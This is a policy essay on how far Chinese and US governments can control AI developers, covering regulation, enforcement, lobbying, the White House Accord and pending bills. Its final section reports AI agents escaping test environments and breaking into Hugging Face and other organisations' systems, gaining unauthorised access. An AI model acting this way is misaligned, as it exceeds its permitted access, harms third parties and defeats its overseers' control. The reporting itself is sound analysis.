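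The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which runs its own tests before the national office decides. Officials call this a filing, but it works like a licence, because the service can't open to the public without it. Baidu, the search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and could not open it to everyone until 31 August. By the end of 2024 the CAC had approved 302 services.

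Foreign companies that want Chinese customers must go through the same process. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC announced on 15 July 2026 that seven AI services for phones had completed their filings, including Apple's and Samsung's. Apple had launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024. Apple also needed Chinese partners, so the filing was probably not the only cause of the delay, but no American or European regulator could have made Apple wait for a licence.

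However, the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in China. A company that trains a model for research, uses it in-house or sells it only abroad doesn't need to file anything. The tests mainly cover what a chatbot says, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. California's SB 53 has far weaker sanctions, but it requires developers to assess catastrophic risks even from models they never release. A national AI law in China might fill the gap. China's planning agency said on 31 July that it would speed up work on one, Merits & Tree reports, but legislators have not passed it.

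### Labels, campaigns and fines

Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The CAC announced the first known penalties almost eight months later, on 28 April 2026. RTP's *China pune plataformas digitais por não identificarem conteúdos gerados com IA* names the products as the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image site Jimeng AI, all of which belong to ByteDance. Officials questioned the platforms, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), but they did not announce a fine.

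Two days later the CAC began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. In such campaigns, officials across the country spend a few months looking for one kind of misconduct and then publish totals. In this one they also checked whether large models were properly registered, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

The first results came on 6 July, after 67 days. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that officials had looked for unregistered models, weak safety reviews and filters, "poisoned" training data and missing labels, and had taken down nine illegal open-source datasets. The table compares the campaign with a similar one in 2025, whose figures come from CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The September figures are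 from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) and appear to cover only the second phase, because two of them are lower than the July totals.

| Results announced | AI products, sites and apps | Items removed | Accounts punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| 6 July 2026 | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | over 2,400 | over 5.6 million | over 49,000 |

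In the July announcement, the CAC also praised Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax (under its Chinese name, Xiyu) and DeepSeek. Huawei had begun checking AI filings and labels in its app store, and Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu had built a model to review images and text. MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek had added checks for tampering with its training data. The CAC did not announce a penalty for any of the five. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) describes this as an investigation "involving" them, which makes them sound like the accused.

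The totals are hard to interpret. Shanghai's regulator told 17 big platforms to review themselves, and between 13 May and 26 June they removed or blocked more than 4.87 million items, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026). If the CAC counted the same way, Shanghai accounted for about four-fifths of the national total. That share probably reflects how thoroughly Shanghai's platforms reported their deletions more than where people were misusing AI.

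Fines under China's Cybersecurity Law are small, even after an amendment raised them from 1 January 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, a company that fails to remove banned content can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), with up to 1 million yuan for each manager responsible, applies only when the consequences are "particularly severe". That maximum would be small next to ByteDance's revenue, as California's $1 million penalty is next to OpenAI's.

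But the law also allows officials to suspend a company's business, close its website or app and revoke its licences, and companies fear these powers far more than the fines. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app, which stayed off them for about 18 months. The CAC eventually fined Didi 8 billion yuan, mostly under a data protection law that allows penalties of up to 5% of turnover.

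So far officials have used the harshest measures against small AI companies. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes two cases published in September. One company in Sichuan had failed to label its output or complete a security assessment, and officials ordered it to take its chatbot offline. Another, in Jiangsu, was reselling access to other companies' models without an assessment, and officials warned it and ordered it to correct this.

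The big companies tend to give way before anyone punishes them. On 15 July new rules took effect for AI services that imitate people. They bar companies from designing such services to replace real relationships or make users dependent, and they add protections for children and the elderly. Alibaba and ByteDance told users that they could no longer create or chat with AI characters from that day, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). The rules don't ban AI characters, according to Merits & Tree's summary. Perhaps the features weren't worth the cost of compliance, but it looks as if two of China's richest companies chose to drop a popular product rather than test what the rules allowed. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and still sells in Europe.

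### Pressure outside the AI rules

Much Chinese enforcement begins with an "interview", in which officials summon a company's managers and tell them what is wrong. The Cybersecurity Law lets officials do this without a court's permission when they find a serious security risk. Foreign companies attend too. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip designed for China. That September, the *Financial Times* reported, the CAC told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying another Nvidia chip. If the report is right, officials were deciding, without a published rule, what hardware the country's best-known developers could train on.

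The Party also has members inside the companies. Its constitution requires a Party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires businesses to accommodate it. These organisations have no formal vote on business decisions in private companies, and outsiders know little about their influence on model training.

Small state shareholdings are better documented. In 2021 a firm backed by the CAC's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the CAC later took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Neither subsidiary's main business is training models, and the state seems to have wanted influence over news and video.

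Larger investments may matter more for AI. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating in May 2026 to lead a financing round for DeepSeek. The deal would have been the fund's first public investment in a Chinese language-model company. Such an investor can ask for board seats and information that a regulator would have to demand. Beijing has also tried to limit the influence of American investors. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American money and had warned Moonshot and ByteDance.

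Chinese officials can also stop people from travelling. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. A year later they imposed stricter travel limits on the founders of a company that had already left China.

### The Manus takeover

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its founders started it in Wuhan and Beijing, and state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek when it launched in March 2025. That summer it moved its head office and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and the deal closed within days.

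Moving to Singapore did not protect the deal. In March 2026 officials called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, issued a one-sentence order telling the parties to undo the takeover, without giving reasons.

O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why officials probably chose this route. Export controls and data rules would not have let them reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have, but only after a long review and a published, reasoned decision. The foreign-investment security rules of 2021 let the agency review and prohibit a deal that nobody had reported to it, though it had never before used them to unwind a completed takeover. The order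 referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, so it didn't matter much that the legal entity was abroad.

Meta complied. A group of former investors, including Tencent, bought Manus back for $2 billion, and Tencent became its largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). The American firm Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the takeover, did not take part. On 1 September, eight months after the affair began, Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge (Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*).

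Beijing's reversal of a finished deal between Meta and a company based in Singapore is the best recent evidence for the view that China can command its developers. But Beijing had two advantages that it wouldn't always have. The founders were in China when the order came, and Meta sold about $18 billion of advertising to Chinese companies in 2024, even though China blocks Facebook and Instagram. It would have been much harder to force a reversal if the founders had stayed in Singapore and the buyer had no Chinese customers.

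Officials have since formalised tougher rules on cross-border deals involving technology or staff of Chinese origin, wherever the company is incorporated, according to The Next Web (2026). Fortune predicts that some founders will respond by setting up their companies abroad from the start.

### Why Beijing often holds back

A government that wants its AI developers to outcompete foreign ones has reasons not to hinder them. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese AI policy has moved between control and growth since 2017, depending on how far behind China's leaders think the country is and how the economy is doing. The drafting of the Interim Measures fits this account. The version published for comment in April 2023 would have required chatbots' answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. By July, with Chinese companies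 well behind OpenAI, officials had replaced this with a requirement to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and had exempted research.

Since then the leadership has committed itself publicly to the industry. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is a cabinet policy for spreading AI through the economy, with particular emphasis on open-source models. When American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese developers accused of training on American models' answers, the commerce ministry defended the developers, saying that many American companies had done the same with Chinese models (MOFCOM). It would be awkward for Beijing to ruin a company it was defending in this way.

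City governments have even more to lose. AI companies in the capital raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Wuhan has proposed subsidising what companies pay to run AI models. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, was drafting a regulation to promote the industry during the national campaign. Provincial and city offices do most of the CAC's enforcement, and they belong to the local governments that are competing to attract AI companies. Some of these offices have probably gone easy on a local champion, but there isn't much direct evidence of this in AI, and Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, did take part in the campaign.

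Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has the most developed account of why Chinese regulation is sometimes weak and sometimes harsh. In her book *High Wire* (2024) she describes a system with a few leaders at the top and many agencies and companies below them. Normally the agencies leave companies alone, because they know the leaders want growth and fear being blamed for damaging it, and problems build up. When the leaders signal that they are angry, every agency tries to show its loyalty at once. Courts and the press are too weak to restrain the agencies, which go too far. When the leaders see the damage to investment and jobs, they call a halt.

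The platform crackdown followed this pattern. It began with Ant in late 2020 and spread to games, tutoring and ride-hailing, and investors lost more than a trillion dollars. By 2023 officials were promising to support the same companies. In February 2025 Xi met business leaders, including Ma, who sat in the front row, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Fortune credits DeepSeek and Manus with helping to end the chill the crackdown left in Chinese technology.

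If Zhang is right, Beijing's power over AI developers is real but crude. Officials can stop a listing or remove apps from an app store, but they are much worse at applying steady, moderate pressure for years, which is what safety regulation usually needs. A serious AI accident in China might then lead to a sudden clampdown on the whole industry. Regulation since 2023 has been somewhat steadier than the theory suggests, with new rules every year, usually after a comment period. But China hasn't yet had a public AI disaster that would test the theory.

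### Control beyond China's borders

China claims some power over foreigners under its amended Cybersecurity Law. The law previously allowed sanctions on people abroad who attacked China's critical infrastructure. Article 77 now covers any foreign organisation or person whose activities endanger the country's cybersecurity, and the police ministry can freeze their assets if the consequences are serious. The article could plausibly apply to a frontier developer whose escaped model hacked a Chinese bank.

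OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China and have few or no assets there for Beijing to freeze. Apple, Microsoft and Tesla have large Chinese businesses, so Beijing could put pressure on American technology companies more generally. That would be closer to a trade war than to regulating AI.

Chinese developers' own exports are a more practical target. Over the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai) to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to Quartz (2026). On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that China bans or restricts. Officials used the same list in 2020, when they added algorithms to it after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok. The addition gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app.

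The draft would restrict exports of the weights and source code of very large models. According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) or rank in the world's top ten for performance, usage or safety. Important data is data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds a third threshold of 10^26 computing operations, the same as California's. It also treats important data as a separate ground for control rather than an extra condition. If that reading is right, the draft would cover many more models.

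AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through programming interfaces, websites and apps, so foreigners could still use the models online. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. In June the US Commerce Department took almost the opposite position, treating a foreigner's use of Claude as an export even though the weights never left the United States. Beijing's version is easier to enforce, and it costs Chinese companies less because they can keep selling online access to foreigners.

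The list was open for comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the list that did this. Companies must register before they sell or license the technology abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can require registration in other cases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

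China's proposed AI export controls would give officials a chance to stop an open-weight release before it happens, which they did not clearly have before. But officials have promised to use this power sparingly. The commerce ministry says that the controls will not cover technology already published and that open-source work will get automatic licences (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*).

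If Beijing became stricter and refused licences for the best Chinese models, it would give up an advantage over American companies. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi encouraged open-source development, and analysts told the German broadcaster DW that Beijing presents openness as its answer to America's mostly closed models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, warns that American companies could lose the world's users, and with them the power to set technical standards.

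Chinese officials can do little about a model once it has been released for download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold, and copies are now on computers all over the world. The CAC can make Chinese websites take down a dataset or a model, but it can't make foreign websites do so.

Political control weakens in the same way. The human rights group HRIC (2026) describes how the Party's requirements increasingly shape the design of Chinese AI systems. A downloaded model keeps some of the resulting training, but the people who download it can retrain it. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published its R1 model, the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version that would answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. R1's licence allowed this, and neither DeepSeek nor the CAC could prevent it.

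## The view that the developers have outgrown governments

Sceptics mostly accept that governments have strong legal powers over AI developers, but doubt that officials will risk using them. Alphabet, Nvidia and Anthropic are each worth more than a trillion dollars, American growth and share prices depend heavily on AI spending, and the armed forces use the companies' models. On this view, a government that depends this much on a company will ask only for what the company is willing to give.

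The best-known version comes from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. In 2021 Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, argued that a handful of technology companies had taken so much control over economies, societies and even national security that they were behaving like sovereigns. He called this a "technopolar" world. His favourite example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. When Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, he refused. Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, writes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. (In 2023 the Pentagon bought Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract, which probably left Musk with less discretion.)

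Bremmer revised the theory in that second article, from 2025. He thinks governments have regained ground through export controls and industrial policy, and that some technology leaders responded by seeking power inside the American government. He now worries less about companies replacing the state than about the two merging. He doesn't apply this to China, where he thinks companies serve the Party's goals.

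*The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives a more cautious scholarly version of this view. Segal argues that the developers understand their technology better than regulators do, so a dramatic breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. He thinks the companies could set technical standards that limit what governments can later require, or cut weaker states off from models in a dispute over tax. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. These figures measure different things, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

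### Dependence

Segal points out that the American armed forces were using Claude in operations against Iran while the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials wanted to punish the company but still needed its product. Something similar happened with SpaceX in June 2025, when Musk and President Trump fell out and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Officials reviewed the contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. But Musk needed the government too. During the quarrel he threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours.

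Governments also depend on the companies' share prices, because so many voters' pensions are invested in their shares. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that American developers use, in a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate Huang, and they did. Nobody has shown that the share price was Trump's motive, and Huang had spent years cultivating him, but presidents don't normally lobby a company's board to keep its chief executive.

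### Lobbying and election money

Nvidia is also the best recent example of successful lobbying. In December 2025, after months of pressure from Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues also report that Commerce Department agents investigating one of Nvidia's big customers for smuggling handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

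In the November 2026 midterm elections, AI money went mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks did most of the spending. The results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
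| Notable donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's super PAC had raised before the election, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The sceptics therefore have a good argument that the winners owed something to an AI developer or its investors, whichever side won.

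But the spending achieved less than the totals suggest. Leading the Future's success rate overstates its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The most expensive race was the June primary in Manhattan, where it opposed Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, reports that Leading the Future's committee spent $8.3 million against Bores while an Anthropic-backed one spent about $15 million for him. Bores still lost by 39% to 35%. Afterwards OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

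Being seen to help the industry is also risky for politicians, because two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The companies' money is probably more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters after the election, so a few friendly senators can be enough to block one.

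### Slow laws and fast models

Bremmer argues that any rules for today's models would be out of date before they took effect. The EU's AI Act offers some support for this. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its main rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

Congress has been slower still. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Meanwhile, OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about thirteen months.

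Courts have the same problem. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024. In 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had changed the market since the case began.

Legislators can write laws that go out of date more slowly by requiring companies to follow their own safety plans or by giving an official broad emergency powers. The Commerce Department needed only a few hours to take Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, using a law from 2018. The slowness of legislation is therefore a better argument against detailed rules than against regulation in general.

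### People who move between companies and government

David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, kept working at his venture capital firm while he held the job. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead the president's AI task force, used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose founders fund Leading the Future. In 2025 the Army commissioned senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and the defence software company Palantir as reserve officers.

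People also move between government and the developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the US government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano, one of her senior staff, had previously worked at OpenAI. A regulator probably could not judge a frontier model without hiring such people, especially when it is short of staff. But an official who expects to work for a developer soon has a reason to be lenient with it.

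This is harder to check because the US framework for reviewing new models before release is secret. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than two dozen other groups, from the left-leaning Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish it. They warned that sharing it only with the largest developers could let those companies capture the process and entrench their position.

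### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September 2026 the heads of several American developers called for slower AI development. Trump replied on 14 September that no industry's leaders had ever asked for rules that would bankrupt them, and he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

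Fifteen days later he invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch and signed a one-page agreement with six of them. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The White House named the document after the term it now uses for all AI. It has four layers of control:

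- the company monitors its models in training and in use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems
- an internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too
- an independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a way of testing models. President Biden had obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies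 in 2023.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders are Kupor; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

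The task force met the six companies on 3 December and set target dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

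Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so the Accord could bring outside auditors into the biggest developers a year earlier. But Illinois has rules on auditors' independence and on publishing their reports, while the Accord lets each company choose its auditor and decide what to do with the findings.

A company that lied about its compliance could still be sued, either by the FTC for making false statements about its own practices or by investors who relied on those statements. Falsely claiming to have hired an auditor would therefore be risky, but hiring a lenient one would be fairly safe because the Accord doesn't define a good audit.

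The Accord let the companies supervise themselves, but the administration had wanted self-policing all along, so this is poor evidence that they forced it to back down. If anything, Trump moved slightly towards stricter oversight, endorsing outside audits about two weeks after his "hoax" remark. By then, a Quinnipiac poll had found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI safeguards.

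### What the bills in Congress would let officials order

None of the main federal bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | What officials could order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, revised in November | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte (Republican) on the July version only | Suspend or restrict a company's development work if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | No binding federal safety standards |
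| MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Independent organisations do the testing, not officials |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Block a release, halt a model in an emergency, limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
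| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Slow down or shut down a system | Excludes incidents during structured testing |
| American AI Security Act, introduced in November | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Hold a model back for a review of 30 to 60 days and require fixes | The company can release if the reviewers miss their deadline |

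The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before the developer's own staff could use them. Officials could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which would in effect let them ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would take effect almost immediately.

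The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California law (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), but it would cover some companies that California's heavier duties don't. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, a developer with only $50 million in revenue would count as large if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. The Act would therefore cover a well-funded start-up with very few customers.

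Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That is about a fifth of OpenAI's expected average daily revenue for 2026. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't have covered that hack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

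All five bills would let officials stop or delay a dangerous model under published rules, whereas Lutnick relied on a private letter in June. Passing one will be hard. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

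### The argument that governments could regulate but should not

Sacks and others who oppose new rules expect little regulation, as the sceptics do. Sacks objects to most of the proposed rules because he thinks they would do more harm than good. He does not think the government is weak, and he defended the June letter to Anthropic.

Competition with China is one argument against regulating American developers. American rules would slow them but not their Chinese competitors, so the United States could lose its lead and its ability to shape how the world uses AI. The Trump administration used this argument in December 2025 when it ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, exempted state laws that protect children online.

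Another argument is that nobody yet knows how to measure the dangers. Sacks has called outside safety assessments "pseudoscience". That is harsh, but evaluators do disagree about what their tests prove, and a licence based on a bad test would block useful models without making anyone safer. House Speaker Mike Johnson makes a milder version of the argument when he says AI legislation can't be rushed.

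Sacks also suspects the motives of developers who ask for rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that only rich companies could afford to follow. Economists have found this pattern in other industries. But the frontier bills mostly exempt small companies, so they would burden Anthropic and its biggest rivals far more than start-ups.

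The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mainly because businesses would adopt AI faster and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also has little bearing on frontier developers, since only two of the 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, California's and New York's, were frontier safety laws.

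The China argument is the strongest of these, and it depends on how much the rules slow developers down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the United States can accept slower progress if it also keeps advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. That is plausible, though the H200 decision suggests that Washington may not maintain those restrictions.

If Sacks's preferences are the obstacle to regulation, different officials could bring it in fairly quickly. But if the sceptics are right instead, even a Congress full of people who campaigned against the industry will end up passing a law the companies can accept.

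### Replies to the sceptics

Governments have beaten very powerful companies before. AT&T had about a million employees when it agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, eight years after the Justice Department sued it. In 2024 the EU's highest court made Apple, then worth more than $3 trillion, pay Ireland about €13 billion in back taxes. But Ireland had argued that Apple did not owe the money, which is some evidence for the view that companies can outgrow governments. Small countries do become dependent on large companies, and in this case the tax was collected only because the EU intervened.

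Comparing companies' market values with countries' economies also exaggerates the companies' power, because a market value is a guess about decades of future profits, while a country's output is what it produces in one year. Such comparisons are common, as World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* notes in its discussion of Bremmer. The US government collects more than $5 trillion in revenue a year, so OpenAI's expected sales for all of 2026 equal less than three days of federal revenue.

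Another reply is that the Accord leaves open the possibility of making its commitments law. This is true but weak, because the text says only that it may make sense to do so "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

More importantly, several developers now ask for federal rules. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September urging them to "act now", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 30 November Amodei published five elements for a federal law, listed in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). They include auditors with the same access as employees and a 60-to-90-day ban on using a new model to help build its successor. He would also let the government block models that fail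 safety tests.

Sceptics would answer that companies ask for rules so that they can write them. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Safety advocates were furious, and four days after the leak Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite the bill. Amodei's November proposal was tougher, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the criticism influenced it. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI still think the proposal is too weak, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

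The developers may also need the government's help to slow down. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. If the leading developers want to slow down together, they will probably need Congress or a regulator to order it, or at least to protect them from such lawsuits.

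## Whether legal powers turn into action

The sceptics and their opponents mostly agree about what the law lets governments do, but disagree about whether officials will do it. This is hard to test because governments rarely face the same problem at the same time. They came close in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. California, the European Commission and the Trump administration all knew about the attack within days, and each had some power to respond.

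### What the agents did

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The most detailed description of the attack is in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, which is suing OpenAI. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the number as about 700. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

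The agents got into systems they had no right to enter, but nobody is known to have been hurt. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents have also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. They gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

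Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems after guessing passwords that it took to be part of the test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

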